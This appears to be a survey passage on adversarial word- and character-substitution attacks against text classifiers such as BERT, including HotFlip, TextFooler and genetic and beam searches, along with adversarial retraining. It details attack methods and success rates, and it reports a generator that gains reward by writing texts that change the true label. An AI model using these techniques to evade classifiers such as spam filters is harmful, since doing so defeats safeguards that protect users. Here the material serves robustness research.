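If an attacker makes several flips at once, the first-order estimate of the total rise is the sum of their scores. The gradients all come from the original text, so each score depends only on the new token at its own position. The best token at each position can therefore be chosen independently, as Lei and colleagues proved for both word vectors and word counts. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general, but maximising this estimate takes little more than sorting the scores.

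The solution to the linearised problem can be badly wrong, as in the subset-sum example with the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 and the score $-(\text{sum} - 14)^2$. At the original sum of 25, the gradient is −22 for every word, so the estimated gains from removing the numbers are 66, 110, 176 and 198. Because all four are positive, the linearised solution is to replace every word, for an estimated gain of 550. This actually reduces the sum to 0 and lowers the score from −121 to −196.

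With at most two replacements allowed, the linearised problem chooses 8 and 9, and the estimate is a gain of 374. The true gain is

$$374 - (8^2 + 9^2) - 2\cdot 8\cdot 9 = 85.$$

The first correction arises because each replacement moves an embedding far enough to change the gradient along the way. The second is the interaction between the two replacements, which separate scores cannot capture. Replacing 3 and 8 would have gained 121, the largest gain possible.

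Distance is a particular problem for text because even synonyms can have embeddings that are far apart. For a given direction, the score also grows with distance, so the approximation is often poor for flips with high scores. Lei and colleagues add that common activation functions such as ReLU have kinks, where the gradient changes abruptly.

To measure how much the approximation weakens an attack, they also attacked a convolutional word-level classifier with three methods, each allowed to replace up to 20% of the words. The first uses only the first-order scores. The second is a greedy search that runs the model on each candidate replacement. The third, their own, picks the five words with the largest gradients, runs the model on the combinations of candidate replacements for those words, keeps the best combination and repeats.

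| Dataset | First-order scores alone | Greedy search with model runs | Gradient chooses positions, model runs choose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (real or fake) | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Email (spam or not) | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Using first-order scores alone took about a seventh as long as greedy search but had much lower attack success rates. The combined method took about a quarter as long as greedy search and had the highest success rates. It beat greedy search partly because the classifier randomly dropped 5% of its units even while under attack, which is unusual. Lei and colleagues note that this noise can hide the gain from a single replacement, which hurts a search that changes one word at a time. The noise does less to explain the poor results of first-order scores alone, which suggest using gradients to narrow the search and model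 runs to make the final choice.

### Beam search

Ebrahimi and colleagues reduce the error from interactions by computing a new gradient after each flip. Their beam search keeps the $b$ most promising texts instead of one, and repeats these steps until it has made at most $r$ flips:

1. Run the model forward and backward on each text in the beam.
2. Score every flip of every text, and add the scores of the flips that led to that text.
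3. Keep the $b$ results with the highest totals.

For three flips $c_1, c_2, c_3$, the total is the score of $c_1$ at the original text, plus the score of $c_2$ after $c_1$, plus the score of $c_3$ after both. The later scores account for the earlier flips, but the total is still a sum of estimates. The forward pass in step 1 also gives the true loss of each text in the beam, so a search could add the next score to that loss instead, with no extra computation.

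A search with beam width $b$ and $r$ flips needs about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes, regardless of the text's length. For $b = 10$ and $r = 20$, this is about 200 of each. Running the model on every possible flip instead would take up to $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ characters, or 2.8 million in the 200-character example.

This example uses invented losses to show the benefit of a wider beam. Suppose the attacker may make two of three flips, A, B and C, each at a different position, and the search measures losses exactly.

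| Flips made | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A and B | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| A and C | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| B and C | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Greedy search takes flip A, then adds flip C, and stops at a loss of 0.50 with the predicted label still correct. A beam of width two keeps both A and B after the first round. In the second round it tries C after B, which raises the loss to 0.90 and changes the predicted label.

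The beam tries every pair in an example this small. With 1,000 flips at different positions, a beam of width two would score only about 2,000 of the roughly 500,000 pairs, so it can miss the best one. If a fourth flip, D, had a loss of 0.37 by itself, the beam would keep A and D and drop B. Best-first search, which researchers later used during training, avoids losing B this way because it keeps the texts a beam would discard in a queue and returns to them when they look best.

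### HotFlip's training experiment

Ebrahimi and colleagues used AG News, which has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items in four classes. Their classifier combines a convolutional layer over characters with a two-layer recurrent network. To preserve meaning, they allowed a change only if the altered word was not in the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". With a beam of 10 and at most 10% of the characters changed, the attack produced a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the items. To cause a misclassification at any confidence, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People could still read the altered items, and their median accuracy in assigning the topic was 85.71%, compared with 87.49% on the originals.

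The search used during training was much weaker than this attack. For each training example, it made one backward pass and applied the highest-scoring flips all at once, changing 20% of the characters. It therefore maximised the linearised loss, with all the errors described above. It left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate. Beam search ran only in the evaluation, which again used flips alone.

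| Training method | Error on unaltered items | Success rate of beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With perturbed character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real flips improved robustness more than training on perturbed embeddings, and both helped more than random changes. Real flips also reduced the error on unaltered items. But beam search still fooled the best model in more than two thirds of attempts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the gap between beam search and the weaker, less compute-intensive search HotFlip used in training. Training against the weaker search still gave some protection against beam search, whereas one-step training on images did not protect against stronger attacks.

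The evaluation used the same operation and the same sort of gradient as the training, so it is unknown how far the result carries over to other kinds of attack. The experiment also includes no check for the overconfidence effect that Raina and colleagues found. Closing the gap by using beam search in training would have required much more computation. A beam of 10 with 20 flips needs about 200 forward and backward passes per example, while the training search needed one of each.

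HotFlip's score works for words too. To preserve the label, Ebrahimi and colleagues required the embeddings of a word and its replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the two words to have the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, or 2% of the SST test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. *OutFlip* (2021) uses the word-level score with similar rules to generate sentences outside the range of requests that a system has learned to recognise.

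### Later evidence on beams over words

HotFlip's own comparison favoured beam search over greedy search, especially when the attack had to produce a confident error. Later results for words are less clear. Kuleshov and colleagues report results for a "beam" search, but their appendices give a beam width of 1 for both of their tasks, which makes it a greedy search. It lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.9%, against 10.9% for a greedy search that takes the words in order of importance. On the DNA task the figures were 8.9% and 12.3%. The "beam" search probably did better because it considers every position at each step. On text, they found that widening the beam did not noticeably improve the adversarial examples.

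Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023), in *BeamAttack*, varied the beam width. Their attack needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. It ranks words by how much the probability of the correct label falls when an unknown-word marker replaces each one. In that order, it tries every candidate replacement for each word in every text in the beam and keeps the best results. It also compares the new texts with those from the previous round, so it can leave a word unchanged. The results against BERT on short film reviews were as follows.

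| Beam width | Attack success rate | Model runs per review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 150 |
| 5 | 91.6% | 313 |
| 10 | 92.6% | 516 |

Using five times as many model runs raised the success rate by 3.6 percentage points. Changing the candidate lists had a larger effect. Taking candidates from BERT's own predictions instead of from word vectors raised the success rate from 89.0% to 93.6% with no more model runs, and using both sources raised it to 95.3% with 140 model runs. However, these gains come from changing the perturbation set, not from searching the same set better.

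Zhu and colleagues also added 1,000 adversarial examples to the training data of a convolutional classifier and retrained it. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 80.4% to 83.3%. The attack's success rate fell only from 99.87% to 99.75%, and the attack needed slightly more replacements and about 8% more model runs against the retrained model. Zhu and colleagues count these small changes as improved robustness.

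*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) added word deletion to the attack and tested it against three classifiers on five tasks, such as detecting rumours and propaganda. One classifier was an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the analysis gives 97.16% overall, with rates from 80% to 100% for individual tasks and models. Against the adversarially trained RoBERTa, the attack succeeded in 87% of cases on rumours and 97% to 100% on the other tasks. BERT-ATTACK, an older attack that uses greedy search, succeeded against the same model in only 32% to 79% of cases.

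Many of these successes would not count under a perturbation set that preserves meaning. Human raters judged a sample of altered texts from the fact-checking task, almost all of them aimed at the adversarially trained RoBERTa. They rated 7% as keeping the original meaning, 63% as changing it and 30% as nonsense. In one case, "stopped being together" had become "stopped being pants". The candidate replacements came from a language model that predicts which words fit the context, and they did not have to resemble the words they replaced. The near-perfect success rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on permitted texts.

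The search was also too slow for training. On propaganda detection, it kept 60 texts in the beam and tried 80 candidates per word in each text. An attack on the adversarially trained RoBERTa took 72 seconds per example. At that speed, attacking all 11,546 of the task's training examples once would take more than nine days.

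## Synonym search and retraining once, 2018 to 2021

HotFlip's word-level attack rarely succeeded, because few replacement words satisfied its rules. Its character flips succeeded far more often, but they produce misspellings, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks are easy to defend against. From 2018, most new attacks replaced whole words with synonyms and changed as many words as needed, up to a cap. Most also didn't use gradients. They were designed for an attacker who can run the model and read its output probabilities but can't see its parameters, so most of the search's computation went into running the model.

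### Where the candidates come from

The attacks differ first in how they build the list of candidate replacements for each word. Liu and colleagues ran their search with three kinds of list on a negative review containing the phrase "a movie with a poor script". The search replaced "poor" with "short" when the candidates were synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. It chose "needy" from neighbours in a word-vector space and "wrenching" from HowNet, a database that describes words by elementary units of meaning. All three replacements changed the classifier's prediction to positive. Each is related to some sense of "poor", but none means "badly written".

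Most attacks that use word vectors use counter-fitted ones, which Mrkšić and colleagues made in 2016 by adjusting existing vectors to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) takes a word's eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance as candidate replacements. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

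WordNet lists synonyms separately for each meaning of a word. *SemAttack* (2022) collects the synonyms for all the meanings and keeps those with the most common part of speech. It doesn't determine which meaning the sentence uses, so it can replace "poor" with "short". According to *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), BERT-ATTACK takes its candidates from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. These candidates fit the sentence but can change its meaning, since "good" and "dreadful" both fit in "The film was ___".

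### What the filters remove

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write the perturbation set as every text that a transformation $T$ can produce and that passes every constraint $C_j$:

$$S(x) = \{\,T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for every } j\,\}.$$

Adding a constraint can only remove texts from this set, so the maximum loss over the set falls or stays the same. A model can therefore look more robust simply because the filter is stricter.

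The most common filter requires a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word. It still allows errors. For example, TextFooler turned "A man with headphones is biking" into "A man with headphones is motorcycle". A language-model filter removes words that are improbable in their context. Alzantot and colleagues use one to reduce each list from eight candidates to four. For a text with 20 replaceable words and no cap on replacements, this cuts the number of possible texts from $9^{20}$ to $5^{20}$, a factor of about 127,000. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reports that such a filter removes 65% of candidates on average.

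TextFooler also compares whole sentences. It converts the text before and after a replacement into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a pretrained network, and rejects the replacement if the vectors are not similar enough. When Jin and colleagues removed this filter, BERT's accuracy under attack on single sentences from film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell only from 4.0% to 3.6%. They attribute the smaller drop to the encoder being less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts under 20 tokens. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that earlier work found the encoder insensitive to mismatched synonyms and even antonyms.

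TextFooler is described as comparing each new text with the original, but its printed algorithm compares it with the current, already altered text, so it is unclear which comparison it uses. If it uses the current text, small changes can add up to a text far from the original, and whether a text is permitted can depend on the order of the replacements. $S(x)$ is then no longer a fixed set, which was Jia and colleagues' objection to recomputing the neighbours during an attack.

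### Genetic search

Alzantot and colleagues search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the better ones:

1. Make 60 altered copies of the text. For each copy, pick a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, run the model on its four remaining candidates, and insert the one that most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants.
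2. Stop if the best copy now receives that label.
3. Otherwise keep the best copy and make 59 children. For each child, draw two parents, with better-scoring texts more likely to be drawn, and take each word at random from one parent or the other.
4. Change one more word in each child as in step 1, and return to step 2. Give up after 20 generations.

If two parents each have one useful replacement, at different positions, a child has a one in four chance of inheriting both. The search can therefore combine replacements that a greedy search would not have made together. It requires a lot of compute, because 20 generations produce about 1,240 texts and each text takes up to four model runs, for a total of up to about 5,000 runs.

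The attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews while replacing at most 20% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues had limited the reviews to 100 words. A greedy version, which repeated the single-word step without a population, succeeded on 52%. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average on one graphics processor. At that speed, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take more than 12 days.

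### Ranking the words first

A search takes less compute if it ranks the words by importance first and then visits each word only once. TextFooler deletes each word and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If deleting "amazing" from "Such an amazing movie!" lowers that probability from 0.95 to 0.60, "amazing" has an importance of 0.35. The score is higher if the deletion also changes the predicted label. TextFooler then goes through the words in order of importance, skipping very common ones, and runs the model on every candidate that passes the filters. If no candidate changes the predicted label, it keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

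The number of model runs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. TextFooler needed an average of 166 runs of BERT for film-review sentences of 20 words, 1,134 for IMDB reviews of 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of 885 words. It reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on the film-review sentences and from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB.

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes instead of searching for the inner maximum. If several candidates change the label, it chooses the one most similar to the original text. This suits an attacker who wants an inconspicuous example, but the result may have a much lower loss than the worst permitted text.

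PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which Ren, Deng and colleagues published in 2019, uses more model runs to rank words. *Semantic Stealth* (2024) says that the attack takes synonyms from WordNet, replaces names with other names of the same type, and finds the substitute for each word that changes the output probability most. It multiplies this change by the word's saliency, which it measures with an unknown-word marker, as BeamAttack does. A word therefore ranks high only if the model relies on it and the list contains a damaging substitute. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the search changed "a fan of Mel Gibson" to "a fan of David Gibson", which changes the meaning of the review but not its label.

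### Combinations over five positions

A search that follows either ranking picks one word at a time and can miss replacements that work only together. In each round, Lei and colleagues' gradient-guided search runs the model on every combination of candidate and original words at the five positions with the largest gradients.

The length of a gradient measures how sensitive the output is at a position, but not which substitute to use there, so Lei and colleagues choose substitutes by running the model on the possible combinations. With three candidates for each of five words, a round needs $4^5 = 1{,}024$ runs, because each word can also stay unchanged. Greedy search on a text with 200 replaceable words would need about 600 runs for one replacement and 3,000 for five. With 15 candidates per word, the maximum Lei and colleagues allow, a round would need $16^5$ runs, or about a million. Since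 their search took only about a quarter as long as greedy search, their filters must usually have left far fewer candidates.

These filters require a minimum similarity between the two words and, for news and Yelp reviews, limit how much the text's probability under a language model may change. The search builds all the word lists before replacing any words, so the set it searches stays fixed. The full attack first paraphrases whole sentences, then starts the word search from the paraphrased text.

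### How much the search matters

Papers that introduced a new search often changed the candidate lists or filters as well, so a higher success rate could come from the search or from those other changes. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack. But when Morris, Lifland and colleagues applied the same constraints to both in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), the genetic search succeeded more often.

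Yoo and colleagues ran a wider comparison in which every search used the same lists and filters. The table gives success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of model runs per successful attack in brackets. Particle swarm optimisation, in the last row, keeps 60 altered texts and mixes each with its best earlier version and with the best text found so far.

| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
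|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| TextFooler's ranking | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% (259) | 58.2% (395) | 95.1% (1,300) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
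| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The synonym lists and filters affect the success rate more than the search method does. Greedy search succeeds 54 percentage points more often with HowNet than with word vectors, while the best and worst search methods with word vectors differ by 17 points. With word vectors, beam search gains 9 points over TextFooler's ranking but needs 29 times as many runs of the model. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when time is limited, and beam search for texts of a sentence or two.

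Visiting the words in random order does surprisingly well in Yoo and colleagues' tests, although Jin and colleagues found the ranking essential. In Jin and colleagues' test, BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences was 68.3% when the attack chose words at random and 11.5% when it used the ranking. But they fixed the share of words replaced, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it succeeded or ran out of words. With word vectors, their search replaced 8.2% of the words in a Yelp review in random order and 6.9% with TextFooler's ranking. The ranking therefore helps most when the attacker may replace only a few words.

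In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue that simple heuristics are enough. On film-review sentences, with the filters of Yoo and colleagues, greedy search fooled BERT in 20.6% of cases with 35 model runs. Always choosing the permitted word farthest from the original fooled it in 12.3% of cases with about five runs. Repeatedly drawing random candidates and keeping those that helped fooled it in 17.3% with 15 runs. Without filters, repeated random draws fooled it in 98.7% of cases with 16 runs, but replaced 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for greedy search.

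Berger and colleagues attribute this to the filters, which leave almost nothing to search. At the required cosine similarity of 0.9, a word in the vector vocabulary has 0.72 neighbours on average, before the other filters apply. They conclude that the constraints are too strict and the models too easy to fool for the benchmark to distinguish between searches. They tested only short texts, though, and the searches differ more on the longer Yelp reviews. They also designed their heuristics only to change the label, so the results don't show that a random search would find the text with the highest loss.

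Liu and colleagues' local search can also undo or exchange earlier replacements, and it reached higher success rates than the original search in 25 of 26 test settings. Whether it needs fewer model runs depends on the comparison:

| Original search and target | Original search | Local search |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic, recurrent network on IMDB | 94.6% (2,257) | 99.3% (665) |
| Particle swarm, BERT on SST-2 | 89.4% (1,642) | 89.6% (344) |
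| PWWS, convolutional network on IMDB | 82.8% (153) | 85.6% (599) |
| TextFooler, BERT on film-review sentences | 78.6% (128) | 92.9% (614) |

It saves runs compared with searches that keep a population, but needs four to five times as many as the two rankings.

### Substitutions that change the meaning

A high success rate is of little use in training if the changed texts no longer deserve their original labels. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The researchers asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. A grammar checker also found more errors in half of TextFooler's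 texts than in their originals.

The papers that introduced the attacks had reported better results. Alzantot and colleagues found that 92.3% of readers' labels matched the original label, and Jin and colleagues found 92% agreement on film-review sentences and a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. A change of meaning can also leave the label correct, which is all that adversarial training requires. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tested labelling with 378 participants, using texts from nine attacks. The participants correctly labelled 88.8% of the original texts, 85.9% of TextFooler's and 71.9% of all the adversarial texts. For two of the attacks, they did little better than chance.

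Whether a word substitution preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl", which hardly matters in a film review. In an entailment task, "a kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so the correct label changes.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so much of its original success depended on texts that people would not accept as equivalent. But stricter thresholds also remove valid synonyms, so the lower figure doesn't show that the models are robust to every valid rewording.

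### What retraining achieved

Researchers tested offline augmentation with several of these attacks. Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews, equal to 4% of the training set, added them to the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified almost all of the added examples correctly, but they found no gain in robustness on the test set. They give no figures for the attack on the new model, so a very small gain is possible.

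Other researchers found gains from retraining. Jin and colleagues added the TextFooler examples that had fooled BERT to its training data, retrained the model, and attacked it again. Lei and colleagues ran their full attack, including sentence paraphrasing, on a random fifth of each training set.

| Retraining by | Model and data | Accuracy under attack before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BERT, film-review sentences | 11.5% | 18.7% |
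| Jin and colleagues | BERT, SNLI | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Lei and colleagues | Recurrent, news | 16.5% | 32.7% |
| Lei and colleagues | Recurrent, email | 31.1% | 50.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | Recurrent, Yelp | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| Lei and colleagues | Convolutional, news | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| Lei and colleagues | Convolutional, email | 48.6% | 54.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | Convolutional, Yelp | 23.1% | 44.4% |

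The gains range from 4 to 21 percentage points, but even the best retrained model misclassified almost half the texts under attack. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose in five of Lei and colleagues' six cases and fell by 0.2 points in the other. Their larger gains may come from using far more adversarial examples than Alzantot and colleagues did, but the attacks, models and data also differ. Lei and colleagues don't say whether they generated new adversarial texts to test the retrained models. If they reused texts made against the old models, their figures overstate the gain.

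Liu and colleagues did attack the retrained models again. On SST-2, they added 553 examples from their local search, equal to 8% of the training set. The success rate of particle swarm search then fell by 3.2 points from 93.7%, and the success rate of local search fell by 2.4 points from 94.1%. On IMDB, the success rate of PWWS fell by 8.7 points after retraining on local-search examples and by 7.4 points after retraining on PWWS examples. (The caption says the model was BERT, but the starting success rates match those reported elsewhere for a convolutional network.) These results support the claim that a better search produces better training examples, but the advantage is only one or two points, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs.

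Invalid substitutions can also make retraining harmful. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered a model's accuracy, while training on examples from their stricter version did not. Wrong labels on some of TextFooler's texts would explain this difference.

### Why stored examples go stale

Retraining lowers the loss on the stored texts, but not necessarily on other permitted versions of the same reviews. A model that has learned to treat "a short script" as criticism may still misclassify a review that says "a needy script", and a new attack will search for wording that still works. Alzantot and colleagues' model had learned the stored examples almost perfectly and was no harder to attack, which fits this account.

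Jin and colleagues also tested two other classifiers on the IMDB texts that had fooled BERT. Neither had trained on these texts, but the convolutional network classified 84.1% of them correctly and the recurrent network 85.1%. Most of the texts were therefore adversarial only for the model that TextFooler had attacked. A retrained copy of that model probably shares more weaknesses with the original than a different kind of network does, so the stored examples may stay useful for somewhat longer than these results suggest.

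Fresh examples would avoid the problem, but generating them took a lot of computation. TextFooler averaged 1,134 model runs per IMDB review, so attacking the 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million runs, and the trainer would have to repeat this for every pass through the data.

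## Generators trained to fool text classifiers, 2017 to 2024

A synonym search repeats much of its work because it has to find which words the classifier relies on separately for each review. A learned attacker, also called a generator, is a model $G$ that takes a text $x$ and produces an altered version. Training adjusts $G$ until its texts tend to fool the classifier. This moves the computation from the search into training, so altering a new text then takes one pass through the generator and no runs of the classifier.

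### The generator's objective

Let $G_\psi(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that a generator with parameters $\psi$ writes $x'$ when it receives $x$. For one training example, the trainer wants a high value of

$$J(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G_\psi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda_1 M(x, x') - \lambda_2 F(x')\big].$$

$M$ is a penalty for changed meaning, $F$ is a penalty for poor fluency, and neither penalty nor its weight is ever negative. The quantity in brackets is the reward $r(x')$. If the generator writes only texts in $S(x)$, then

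$$J(\psi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x', y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y),$$

because penalties only subtract and an average can't exceed the largest value. $J$ is then a lower bound on the inner maximum. It reaches the maximum only if the generator always writes a worst permitted text and that text has no penalty.

The bound fails if the generator can leave $S(x)$. Suppose the worst permitted version of "Such an amazing movie!" has a loss of 0.92, while "Such a dreadful movie!" has a loss of 4.6 under the label "positive". If the penalties on the second text add up to 2, its reward is still 2.6, which is more than 0.92, so the generator learns to write it. Giving every text outside $S(x)$ a reward of zero would restore the bound, since the loss is never negative. But that requires a reliable test of whether the label still applies, and the meaning filters used in synonym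 search are not reliable.

### Getting a gradient past the choice of words

To improve the generator by gradient ascent, the trainer needs to know how the reward changes with $\psi$. The classifier's gradient gives the effect of moving a word's embedding, but the generator assigns probabilities to words and then picks one. Suppose it gives "wonderful" a probability of 0.50 and "extraordinary" 0.30, and picks the more likely word. Raising the second probability to 0.31 doesn't change the text, so the derivative is zero. At the point where "extraordinary" overtakes "wonderful", the text changes abruptly and there is no derivative. Drawing the word at random doesn't help, because a small change in the probabilities doesn't alter a word already drawn.

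The expected reward, however, changes smoothly with the probabilities. Since $\nabla G = G\,\nabla \log G$,

$$\nabla_\psi \sum_{x'} G_\psi(x' \mid x)\, r(x') = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim G_\psi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x')\,\nabla_\psi \log G_\psi(x' \mid x)\big].$$

This is the REINFORCE form of the policy gradient. The right-hand side is an average, so the trainer can estimate it from a few sampled texts. The estimate requires the value of each reward but not its gradient, so the method also works against a classifier whose parameters are hidden.

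The estimate is noisy because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so every word gets credit for the same reward, even if only one of them fooled the classifier. To reduce the noise, trainers replace the reward $r(x')$ with $r(x') - b$, where the baseline $b$ is usually some average of rewards. A baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled text leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\psi \log G_\psi$ averages to zero.

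### One update with two rewrites

Suppose the generator can change only the word "amazing". It writes "wonderful" with probability 0.5, writes "extraordinary" with probability 0.3, and keeps "amazing" with probability 0.2. The trainer samples two rewrites. "Such a wonderful movie!" gets a reward of 0.1 and "Such an extraordinary movie!" gets 0.7. The baseline is their mean, 0.4, and subtracting it from each reward gives −0.3 for the first rewrite and +0.3 for the second.

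The generator computes its three probabilities from three raw scores with a softmax. The gradient of a sampled word's log-probability is one minus its probability for that word's own score, and minus the probability for each other score. In the order wonderful, extraordinary, amazing, the two samples contribute

$$-0.3\,(0.5,\,-0.3,\,-0.2) + 0.3\,(-0.5,\,0.7,\,-0.2) = (-0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0).$$

Adding this to the raw scores (a step size of 1) gives the new probabilities below. The last column shows the result of the same step without a baseline.

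| Word | Before | After, with baseline | After, without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| extraordinary | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| amazing | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Without the baseline, "amazing" loses probability only because neither sample contained it. With thousands of words and few samples, such chance effects can dominate training.

An attacker who can see the classifier's parameters can instead use the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the log-probabilities and sharpens the result until one word has a weight near 1 and the others are near 0. Multiplying these weights by the embedding table gives the classifier a vector very close to a real word's embedding. Gradients can pass through every step, but the classifier receives slight mixtures of words during training rather than actual text.

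### Early attacks on fixed classifiers

*DANCin SEQ2SEQ* (Wong, 2017) used the policy gradient to train a generator against a spam filter that was 96.0% accurate. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs the words in a message and ignores their order. It stayed fixed, so the generated examples served only to attack it. The reward was a weighted average of the probability the filter gave to "not spam" and the similarity between the original and the rewrite, as measured by a separate network.

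The generator did poorly in the main run, on 1,717 spam messages, and none of the examples Wong shows from it got past the filter. In one, the probability of "not spam" rose from 0.00008 to 0.002. The generator also learned to write strings of office words from the Enron emails in the data, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda". The reward favored this even when its two parts had equal weight. An unaltered spam message scores about 0.5, all of it for similarity, while an unrelated string that the filter accepts with certainty scores 0.5 plus half of whatever similarity remains. A faithful rewrite that passed the filter would score nearly 1, but the generator rarely produced one because spam and office email share so little vocabulary.

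In every experiment, the output decayed into a few repeated tokens within one to four epochs. Wong attributes this to the instability of training in the style of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator while the discriminator learns to recognise the generator's output. But only the generator was learning here, so a changing discriminator can't be the cause. Wong also suggests sparse rewards, which are a more likely explanation. Training on only the 171 messages that the filter classified with the least confidence gave more promising rewrites at first, but the output eventually collapsed in the same way.

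Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, started from a much better generator. They first trained it on five million pairs of paraphrases, with misspellings mixed in, so that it could already write plausible variants before any reward arrived. Their reward gave a weight of 1 to lowering the probability of the correct label, 0.5 to similar meaning and 0.25 to similar spelling. As the baseline they used the reward of the text the generator writes when it always picks the likeliest word, so a sampled text gains probability only if it beats the generator's current best guess. (The printed formula applies the update to the likeliest text instead of the sampled one, presumably by mistake.)

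Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator reduced the accuracy of a convolutional classifier on IMDB from 89.95% to 18.5%. Before the reward training, it reduced accuracy only to about 56%. On AG News, it reduced the accuracy of a character-level classifier from 89.11% to about 25%, compared with about 59% before the reward training. Readers gave 94.6% of the successful examples the original label, but rated their similarity to the original text at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. Vijayaraghavan and Roy didn't train a classifier on the examples.

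### Earning reward by changing the label

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of how often a generator cheats. Its generator is a variational autoencoder, which compresses a text into a short random vector and writes a new text from that vector and a chosen label. The generator is trained through the Gumbel-softmax, with a loss that rewards fooling a fixed convolutional classifier. For each label, a discriminator learns to tell generated texts from real ones with that label, and the loss penalizes the generator when the discriminator succeeds.

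| Data | Discriminators | Attack success rate | Texts with a valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review snippets | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Film-review snippets | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the generator got supposedly positive reviews classified as negative by writing "bad" in them, which was the easiest way to do it. The success rate was nearly the same with and without discriminators. Even with them, about a quarter of the texts were invalid.

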